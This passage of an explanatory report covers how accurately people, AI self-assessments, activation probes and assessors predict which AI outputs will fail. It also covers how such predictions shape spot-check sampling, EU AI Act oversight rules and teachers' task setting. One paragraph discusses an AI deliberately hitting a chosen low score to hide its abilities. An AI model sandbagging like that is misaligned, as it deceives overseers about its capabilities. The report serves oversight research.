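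METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. These developers were in effect predicting, task by task, where AI would help, but their predictions can't be scored because the tasks they held back are missing from the data.

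For the returning developers, the original forecast of a 24% time saving would now fall well inside the interval. But professionals may still be overestimating. In a May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean a time saving of two thirds on the same work (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

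### Few professionals have forecast single results

Few studies seem to have asked engineers, doctors or other professionals to predict an AI's success item by item before seeing its work, partly because such forecasts are expensive to collect. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied AI systems' forecasts on long coding tasks but did not collect human forecasts, because they would have been far more expensive than on trivia questions.

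One forecast in mathematics comes from First Proof, a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four systems did on ten problems. Before the test, the contributors described how hard their problems were, and two of them, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, also estimated an AI's chances. They gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60 to 70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40 to 50% chance of verifying the construction correctly. None of the four systems produced an acceptable proof.

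If each system had an independent 40 to 50% chance of success, all four would fail 6 to 13% of the time. But three of them relied on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, so their failures probably weren't independent, and a single problem can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Payne and Wang do seem to have correctly predicted where the systems would have trouble. The referees found that one system cited a nonexistent result at a crucial point, and that another gave only a vague paragraph for the most important step.

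Other contributors estimated only how hard their problems were for people, which did not reliably predict how the AI systems would do. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on their problem, and two of the three systems that submitted an answer solved it. No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's problem, which had taken about two weeks of part-time work.

Such forecasts also go out of date quickly. ProofCouncil, a system built by academics, solved six of the ten problems in June. In October, it solved nine of ten new problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

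Professional ratings made for other purposes can also serve as rough forecasts. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems that mathematicians have graded by significance, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematical discovery, gives the results as of autumn 2026:

| Grade | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
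| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

An overseer who expected AI to solve the less significant problems first would have had an AUC of only about 0.57. The mathematicians were not trying to predict AI, and people helped with five of the ten solutions, so this is better evidence of how well significance predicts AI success than of the mathematicians' judgment.

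Doctors have judged AI diagnoses case by case, but after seeing them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first made their own diagnosis from an image of the ear and then saw the AI's. The two differed in 499 cases. The clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were then right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104, where their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. These numbers imply an AUC of at least 0.76 for their decisions to accept or reject, which is good, but it measures how well they judged diagnoses they had already seen. They might have been much worse at predicting which images the AI would misread.

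Forecasts of overall scores have been more successful. Epoch AI reviewed predictions of AI's 2025 scores on several benchmarks and found that the median forecast was mostly close to the result, except on a cybersecurity test, where it was 20 percentage points too low. Like teachers, forecasters can predict a total score well without knowing which answers will be wrong.

### Asking the AI

An overseer could instead ask the AI whether it will succeed. This line of work goes back to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced the "probability that I know" and found that language models could predict, to some extent, which questions they would answer correctly.

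In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, each requiring changes to several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one version, it made the estimate before the work began, and could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. In another, it made the estimate afterwards and could also read the proposed solution. In a third, it was told to look for bugs in the solution before estimating.

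| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

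The paper's most striking comparison is between Gemini's 77% estimate after the work and its 22% success rate. Gemini's forecasts before the work were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room for lower forecasts on riskier tasks.

Overconfidence is easier to fix than a poor ability to tell successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates to fit its actual results, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, stayed at 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before starting work, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

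All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one example, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success for a change to a web browser because the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. The reviewing agent estimated 82% after reading a neat-looking solution that in fact failed.

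This advantage may not be real. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant, and other studies suggest the opposite. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for estimates throughout 499 programming tasks. For four of the models, the final estimates separated success from failure significantly better than the first ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found confidence more informative after answering than before in nearly all settings. An overseer deciding what to delegate still needs the earlier forecast, which these results suggest is sometimes about as good as the later one.

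Barkan and colleagues tested how well AI models could predict their own success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where both calibration and discrimination seemed to be improving.

The same researchers tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model could decline any contract, and saw the results of those it accepted. It could do about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, though it got no better at telling which ones it could do. Being selective can raise profits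 because it lets a model use what it already knows about its abilities. For example, a model that accepts 50 contracts out of 100 and can do 30 of those earns $10. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned about nothing.

A system can also make a forecast by declining to answer. In the October round of First Proof, a Claude-based system called Siege submitted solutions to only five of the ten problems, and three were correct. Its success rate was 60% on the problems it answered and 30% on the full set, but it's unclear how many of the other five it would have solved.

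An AI's forecasts are useful to an overseer only if they are honest, however well the AI knows its own abilities. Barkan and colleagues point out that a system trying to hide its abilities by reaching a chosen low score would need to know which questions it can answer. They think current models would miss that score noticeably because they are overconfident.

### Reading the model's internal activations

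A model's internal state may contain information about its chances that its stated confidence doesn't. While a language model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used these to predict whether the answer would be right before the model had produced a word of it. Their method has four steps:

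1. Give the model many questions and record the activations of one layer at the end of each question.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the activations for the questions it got right, and separately for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction running from "wrong" to "right".
4. For a new question, measure how far its activations lie along that direction.

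If *h* is the new question's activations, *m* the midpoint between the two averages, and *w* the difference between them, the score is

score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, which averaged (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. The difference between these averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activations (4, 2) is (1.5, 1) away from the midpoint, so its score is (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7. A positive score means the question's activations are closer to the average for right answers than to the average for wrong ones. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

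The researchers trained this predictor on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with an "assessor", a separate predictor that learns from the text of the questions and the model's past results. These are the average AUCs across the six models:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Assessor (question text) | Activations |
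|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training topic) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School maths word problems | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The assessor was slightly better than the activations on trivia, but the activations were far more informative on most other subjects. This is presumably because the assessor had learned which trivia topics each model was weak on, and those patterns don't carry over to arithmetic. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, however, stated confidence did better than the activations on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84).

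No method worked well on the word problems. The activations contain some useful information about them, because a direction trained on the word problems themselves gave reasonable predictions, but the direction learned from trivia doesn't transfer. An overseer would therefore need scored examples from each kind of work, though perhaps not many. On trivia, training on 160 questions was enough for solid performance, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on nearly 50,000.

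Some of what this method detects may be obvious to people. Among the birth years that one model got right, the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and an overseer could also guess that a model knows more about famous people. The study had no human participants, so it is unclear how much the activations add to such guesses. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the leading commercial models don't have. The models in the study answered directly, but if a model reasons at length first, its success may depend on steps it has not yet taken when it finishes reading the question.

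### Learning from past results and rated demands

An assessor needs only a model's past results, not access to the model itself. The assessor's weakness on new subjects may come from relying on the wording of questions, so some researchers instead describe questions by what they require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", a collection of benchmark questions rated by what they require. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the ratings follow written scales called DeLeAn, which cover several kinds of knowledge and thinking and give each question a profile of demands. Researchers run a model on the rated questions and train an assessor to predict the model's success from the profiles. The assessor can then make a prediction for any new question that has ratings.

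This addresses a weakness of the Rasch model, which gives each question a single difficulty. Suppose an AI has broad knowledge but reasons poorly, and its chance of success is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6 − knowledge demand − 2 × reasoning demand)))

| Question | Knowledge demand | Reasoning demand | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Logic puzzle | 1 | 4 | 5% |
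| Easy question | 1 | 1 | 95% |

The first two questions have the same total demand but very different chances of success. An overseer can also see why a forecast is low, which is hard to tell from activations or from the numbers behind a text-based assessor. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) suggests a simpler version that needs no trained predictor. Developers would rate how complex a task is and look up how often an agent succeeds on benchmark tasks of similar difficulty, instead of relying on the agent's overall score.

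The results of other AI models can be an even stronger guide. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed 3,492 attempts by seven recent models at 500 programming problems, of which 994 failed. For attempts still running after 20 steps, they compared several ways of predicting failure:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Share of 16 other models that failed the problem | 0.92 |
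| Which model made the attempt | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.93 |
| The agent's last eight steps | 0.62 |
| All of the agent's steps so far | 0.63 |

Watching an agent work for 20 steps was far less informative than knowing how other models had done on the same problem, and adding what was seen to the other information did not improve the forecasts. One reason is that the models failed on many of the same problems. All seven failed on 64 problems, which account for 45% of all the failures.

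An overseer usually can't reach the 0.92. It requires scored attempts at the same problem from 16 other models, and an overseer who can score those can score the new model's attempt directly. So Shi and Assunção treat it as a diagnostic, not a practical predictor. But it shows that the order of difficulty is largely the same across AI models, even where it differs from the order for people. A record of where earlier models failed could therefore be a good starting point for predicting how a new one will do on similar work.

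Shi and Assunção criticize predictors that detect hard problems rather than attempts that are going wrong. The distinction matters when deciding whether to restart an agent, because a second attempt at a problem beyond its ability will probably fail too. An overseer deciding which tasks to delegate, however, mostly needs to know which ones are hard for AI.

Chance limits the accuracy of all these methods. In another dataset, two older Llama models attempted each of 522 problems at least four times. Problem difficulty explained 53% of the variation in results. Another 42% came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same problem, which nobody could have forecast beforehand. Newer models may be more consistent, but we can't tell from the results of the seven recent models because they attempted each problem only once.

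### People and software on the same forecasts

The few direct comparisons between people and software are about predicting research outcomes, not whether an AI will answer correctly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), experts on language models predicted which research idea in each of 45 pairs would work better. The majority vote of five experts was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as guessing. The best expert on each topic reached 60.0%, and a language model system that the researchers built for the task reached 64.4%.

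The system got seven more pairs right than the majority vote, a clear lead, but only two more than the best experts. These experts' score overstates their skill, because the researchers picked them by their results on these same pairs.

By contrast, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that people predicted better than GPT-4o when both saw the same evidence about 100 possible advances in AI research. People were right on 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions and 67.0% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 52.5% and 40.0% for GPT-4o. Some of the advances had already happened. Participants were supposed to skip any they recognized, but they may have remembered more than they realized. Unlike the system in the other study, GPT-4o had no special training for the task. It also dates from 2024, so a current model might do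 considerably better.

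## What prediction accuracy means for spot checks

A spot check is a close review of only some of an AI's outputs. It can catch errors before they do harm, or estimate how many errors there are. An editor about to publish a batch of summaries mainly wants to catch errors, while a manager deciding whether to keep the system needs to know the error rate. The best sample for catching errors contains the answers most likely to be wrong, so it is a misleading guide to the error rate among the rest.

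Suppose an AI has given 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and the overseer has time to check 100. Before looking at any of them, the overseer flags 200 items as risky:

| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

These flags have an AUC of about 0.61, within the range estimated earlier for German teachers. They could equally come from software that predicts the AI's errors.

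### Catching errors and counting them

A random sample of 100 answers will contain about 5 errors, compared with about 10 in a random 100 of the flagged answers, so even these mediocre predictions double the number of errors the overseer sees. But 30 of the 50 errors are among the unflagged answers, which nobody checks. The 10% error rate in the flagged sample is also twice the true rate, so an overseer who reported it as the system's error rate would make the AI look much worse than it is.

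*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an example of how much a scorer's measured reliability can depend on the sample. An automatic scorer flagged responses in which language models made unsupported claims about things that don't exist, such as invented films. In a sample loaded with difficult cases, 68% of its flags were correct. In a sample balanced across models and types of prompt, 87% were. Neither figure is exact, because the reference labels came from another language model.

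### Sampling both groups

The overseer can use the flags and still get an unbiased estimate by checking a random sample from each group and weighting the two error rates by the size of the groups. If the samples happen to match the true rates, the estimate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 5%

The remaining question is how to divide the 100 checks. If *W* is a group's share of all answers, *p* its error rate and *n* the number of checks in it, the standard error of the estimate is

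√( *W*₁² *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂² *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

This is smallest when each group's number of checks is proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. Here that is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060 for the flagged group and 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.152 for the other, so about 28 checks should go to flagged answers and 72 to the rest. Other divisions catch more errors but measure the rate less well:

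| Flagged answers checked | Other answers checked | Errors met | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | No estimate for the whole set |
| 80 | 20 | 8.8 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 50 | 6.9 | 2.3 points |
| 28 | 72 | 5.5 | 2.1 points |
| 100 at random from all 1,000 | | 5.0 | 2.2 points |

(The standard errors would be slightly lower after allowing for the fact that the checks cover a tenth of all the answers.)

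The best division is only slightly more precise than ignoring the flags. A purely random check would need about 106 answers instead of 100 to match its precision. Better predictions would help more, but mainly with catching errors. If the 200 flagged answers held 40 of the 50 errors, checking 100 of them would find about 20 errors, four times as many as a random check. The standard error under the best division would fall only from 2.2 to 1.7 points.

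An overseer who doesn't know the error rates of the two groups in advance can't calculate the best way to divide the checks between flagged and unflagged answers. Dividing them in proportion to the size of the groups, with 20 flagged answers and 80 others, is a safe choice. The standard error is then just under 2.2 points, and the result can hardly be worse than that of a random check, however bad the flags are.

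Simulated checks of a real model's answers show the same pattern. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, used 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% correctly. They grouped its answers by the confidence it had stated, drew 200 to check, and repeated this 5,000 times. When they divided the checks among the groups in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. The best possible division, which requires knowing the correct answers already, lowered the error only to 2.41 points. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points.

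Dividing the checks equally among the groups raised the error to 4.56 points. GPT-5.5 gave most of its answers similar confidence, so equal division put many checks into small groups and too few into the large one. An overseer who divides checks equally among topics or departments of very different sizes also risks a larger error.

Choi and colleagues used the stated confidence only to sort the answers, so it didn't have to be calibrated. An overseer's flags don't have to be calibrated either, if they are used only for sorting.

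*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also finds a modest saving. In its setup, a language model rates outputs, and a smaller number of human reviews correct its ratings. Varying the rate of human review across groups of outputs reduced the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9%. The saving was this large only when the model predicted human ratings very well in one group and poorly in another.

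### When the flags point the wrong way

Predictions can also make a spot check find fewer errors than random sampling would. If the 200 flagged items held only 5 of the 50 errors, checking 100 of them would find two or three, about half as many as a random check of the same size. The error rate in the sample would be about 2.5%, half the true rate, which would falsely reassure the overseer.

This could easily happen after an update, as in the earlier example, where the overseer kept checking only contracts although the new model made most of its errors on invoices. It could also happen if an overseer flagged items people find hard but the AI made most of its mistakes on items people find easy.

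Targeted checks find more errors than the same number of random checks only if the error rate is higher among flagged items than in the whole set. In the example, 200 items chosen at random would contain about 10 errors, so 200 flagged items would need to contain more than that. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the items keeps the overall estimate from being skewed even when the flagged items' rate is no higher. If the rate were 2.5% for the flagged 20% of items and 5.625% for the rest, the estimate would still be 5%: 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 5.625% = 5%.

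Checking both groups also lets the overseer test whether the flags work, although one round of checks is usually too few. With 28 flagged answers and 72 others, the overseer in the original example would expect to find about three errors in each group. The true gap between the two error rates is about 6 percentage points, but an estimate from one round has a standard error of about 6 points too. After ten rounds, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the overseer can be fairly confident that the flags are informative.

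### When the reviewer misses errors

The calculations above assume that the reviewer recognises every error, but participants in Zhou and colleagues' study accepted many wrong answers. If the reviewer recognises 70% of the errors in the answers they check and never rejects a right answer, a random check finds 3.5 errors instead of 5, and a check of flagged answers finds 7 instead of 10. Targeting still doubles the number of errors found, but 43 errors now get through even with targeting.

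The estimated error rate falls to 3.5%, whether the overseer samples at random or weights two groups. Checking more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Dividing by 0.7 corrects the estimate to 5% but raises its standard error to about 2.6 points.

If the reviewer also rejects some right answers, the correction has to allow for both kinds of mistake. Choi and colleagues give a formula for an imperfect checker, which for error rates becomes

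true error rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who recognises 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of right answers would reject 5.4% of a representative sample. The formula turns this back into (5.4 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 5%. The uncorrected figure is nearly right here because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. The rejections are still a poor guide to which answers are wrong, since more than a third of the rejected answers would be correct.

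To use the formula, the overseer needs to know how often the reviewer errs. The overseer can estimate this by mixing in answers already known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. Twenty such answers would measure a detection rate of 70% only to within about 10 points either way, which adds uncertainty to the formula's result.

The share of errors a reviewer catches may also differ between flagged and unflagged answers. A reviewer who knows which answers the overseer flagged might check those more carefully and catch, say, 90% of the errors in them but only 60% of the errors in the rest. True error rates of 10% and 3.75% would then appear to be 9% and 2.25%, and flagged answers would seem four times as likely to be wrong as the rest, when they are really less than three times as likely. It is therefore better not to tell the reviewer which answers were flagged.

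*Governance by Evidence* (2025) took a similar precaution in a real audit. The researchers used an AI pipeline to look for regulated kinds of data in 19,405 papers, and a person then reviewed 1,000 records without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. After the audit, the researchers reduced one of the pipeline's main counts to about 41.5% of its original value. This made the total more believable, but it didn't identify which findings were wrong in the papers nobody had reviewed.

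A reviewer's overall accuracy, like a hit rate, means little without the base rate. In Choi and colleagues' study of language models checking each other, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but accepting every answer would have been right 81% of the time. Correcting for Claude's mistakes would have taken about four times as many human-checked answers as having people check a random sample. Using a model as the checker reduced the human work in only 6 of 56 pairings on the text questions and in none on a set of questions with images.

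### When a check finds nothing

An overseer who finds no errors in 100 random checks can't rule out an error rate of about 3%. If 3% of the answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 100 checks would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the "rule of three", if an overseer finds no errors in *n* random checks, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To bring the limit down to 1%, the overseer would need about 300 checks without an error.

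The rule holds only if the reviewer would have recognised any error. If the reviewer detects 70% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of 100 is just over 4%. The rule also applies only to the group the overseer sampled. A hundred clean answers from the flagged group would limit the error rate among the other flagged answers, but not among the 800 that nobody sampled.

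### Choosing which answers to review

The chance that an answer is wrong isn't the only reason to review it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should also consider how easily they could fix the error, how much harm it would do and how long the review would take. Their score for an answer is

review value = chance of error × chance of fixing it × harm / time

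Suppose one answer has an 80% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer could fix only one in ten such errors. Another has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer could fix nine in ten. If the errors are equally harmful and the reviews take the same time, reviewing the second answer is worth 4.5 times as much, because it has a 36% chance of fixing an error, compared with 8% for the first.

The researchers tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. When there was time to review 144 answers, choosing them at random left 80% of the errors unreviewed, while ranking by risk left 60.5%. Ranking by review value left 60%, the lowest possible figure, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of 360 errors. The two rankings therefore found almost the same number of errors, but the available evidence was enough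 to correct about 43 of those found by risk and about 102 of those found by review value.

This is an advantage if the aim is to correct answers. It matters less if the reviewer can withhold a wrong answer, which earns no credit in the study. Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to fix. Software chose which answers to review, from a set in which half the answers were wrong. An overseer looking for 50 errors in 1,000 answers has a much harder task, so the near-perfect rankings show what good predictions could achieve but don't show that people can predict that well.

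Overseers can also improve their choice of what to check as results come in. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested an automatic auditor on an AI pipeline that reads clinical notes for 28 kinds of information, such as a patient's housing or substance use. The pipeline agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100% between categories. The auditor wasn't told which categories were weak, but it learned to sample them more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. An overseer with a few hundred checks could do something similar by hand, as long as the errors cluster in categories that the overseer can identify before checking.

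Tax audits have the same two purposes. The US Internal Revenue Service uses them to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the whole population. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) simulated ways of choosing whom to audit. A model that learned only from random audits recovered $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than one that also learned from targeted audits. So the results of targeted checks are worth keeping because they help predict where the next errors will be, even though they can't give the overall error rate by themselves.

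### What it is worth to know where an AI is reliable

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans calculates the value of knowing an AI's reliability task by task. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. Between two of these points, it makes the best estimate it can from both. For a task at distance *a* from one point and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units long and 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units long.

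The value of using the AI on a task is

1 − error/*q*

where 1 is the value of a perfect answer and 0 the value of doing without the AI. The number *q* is the largest error at which using the AI still pays, so it is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to correct. If *q* is 1, using the AI gains 0.5 in the middle of the short gap and loses 1 in the middle of the long one.

A user who can't see the gaps has to use the AI for everything or for nothing. Gans shows that this choice depends on *R*, which is *q* divided by the average error over all tasks. Using the AI for everything is worth 1 − 1/*R*, so it pays only if *R* is above 1. A user who knows the expected error on each task can use the AI only where it helps. Gans's formulas give these values:

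| *R* | Using the AI for everything | Best choice without knowing the gaps | Knowing the error on each task | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Less than 0.01 |

At *R* = 1, an AI that is worthless to the uninformed user gives the informed user, who delegates about 60% of the tasks, about a third of the value of perfect answers. The informed user's knowledge is most valuable when the AI is almost good enough to use for everything. Once the AI is much better than that, it does too few tasks badly for the knowledge to matter.

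The last column also shows how much effort it is worth spending to learn the AI's reliability. If this takes 0.1 per task, in the same units, it is worthwhile at *R* = 0.5 and *R* = 1 but not at *R* = 2. By this reasoning, requiring people to assess every task makes sense for an AI on the borderline but can waste time as the AI improves. However, in the model, losses are proportional to squared error. If a few errors are catastrophic, finding them will be worth more than the table shows.

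The table also assumes perfect knowledge. Human overseers often predict only a little better than chance, so they would get a small part of these gains. The model is theoretical, with knowledge scattered at random along a single line, so its numbers illustrate the argument and don't measure any real system.

Gans also explains how a benchmark can understate the average error users will meet. If a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing it spends 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark with one question from each gap gives too little weight to the long gaps, where most tasks fall and the AI is least reliable. If the AI's knowledge were scattered randomly, the average error users met would be twice what the benchmark shows. An overseer who checks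 only flagged answers and takes their error rate as typical makes the opposite mistake. Weighting each group by its share of the real work corrects both.

A user who delegates only the tasks that seem safe may never find out that an update has made the AI good at the others, which the paper calls an "abstention trap". Similarly, an overseer may leave a group of answers out of spot checks because they once seemed safe. To guard against both problems, overseers can check a few unflagged answers at random and occasionally give the AI tasks they normally keep back.

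### The legal duty to understand a system's limits

Knowing where an AI system fails is becoming a legal matter in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must be supplied to users in a form that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to watch for unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret and override the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

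For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each of them recognised 70% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, 9% of false matches would still get past both. The real share would probably be higher, because a face that misleads one person is likely to mislead the other. The law allows exceptions, including for police and border control.

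These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a more general duty on organisations that provide or use AI. They must now take measures to help their staff understand it well enough, but no longer have to ensure that they do.

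Article 14 sets no standard for how well an overseer must understand a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to define effective oversight, which it says requires a proper understanding of the system's limits. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and neglects how design and working conditions cause people to over-rely on it. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias.

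Item-level predictions would be easier to test than awareness. An organisation could ask its overseers to flag risky items before seeing the answers, have someone check random samples of the flagged and unflagged items, and compare the error rates. It would need far more than 100 checks to judge a single overseer fairly, because with 100 the useful flags in the example would often look no better than chance.

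## What prediction accuracy means for setting task difficulty

Predictions also help people decide how hard to make tasks. A teacher who expects a pupil to find an exercise trivial will choose a harder one, and AI developers look for training problems that the model solves only some of the time. A wrong prediction here wastes the pupil's practice or the model's training, rather than letting an error through as it would in a spot check.

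### Matching tasks to pupils

In *The Quality of Pupil Learning Experiences* (1984), Bennett, Desforges and Cockburn, working with Wilkinson, studied how well tasks in English primary schools suited the children. They recorded what each teacher intended, watched the children work, and examined what the children had understood. Bennett's *Changing Perspectives on Teaching-learning Processes in the Post-Plowden Era* (1987) reports that about 40% of the tasks matched the pupils' capabilities. Tasks tended to be too hard for weaker pupils and too easy for abler ones. *Understanding the primary mathematics classroom* (Cockburn and Iannone, 2005) puts the share of mismatched tasks in early mathematics alone at 57%.

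Galton (1987), in *Change and Continuity in the Primary School*, calls this pattern "teaching to the mean". It is what we would expect from teachers who underestimate the differences between their pupils. Suppose a teacher wants every pupil to succeed half the time, and so sets each task at the pupil's estimated ability on the Rasch scale. The estimates are in the right order but only half as far apart as the real abilities:

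| Pupil | Real ability | Estimated ability and task difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 73% |

This teacher has perfect rank-order accuracy and still gives two of the three pupils unsuitable work.

Not every mismatch comes from a bad prediction, though. Galton's own project, Oracle, observed more than a hundred teachers in the late 1970s. The teachers had classes of 25 to 38 and mostly taught one child at a time, so they kept the others busy with undemanding tasks. A teacher might set such a task knowing it is too easy. This could explain the easy work that strong pupils got, but not the hard work that weak pupils got. The teachers also gave little feedback on finished work, so they could miss that a child had reached the right answer by an unsuitable method.

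Cockburn and Iannone returned to the question about 20 years after the original study. They chose six teachers of year 1 classes (ages five to six) with outstanding inspection results, and followed six children in each class for three weeks. According to their preliminary findings, the tasks matched the children about as well as in the 1980s. One able boy, Donald, did exceptionally well in a test before the observations began, and in the early lessons he seemed bored by work that was too easy. On the seventh day he was confused and failed at tasks he had completed two weeks before, although he wasn't ill and the teaching was as good as usual. Even a teacher who knew Donald's test result would have misjudged him that day.

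### Whether accurate teachers' pupils learn more

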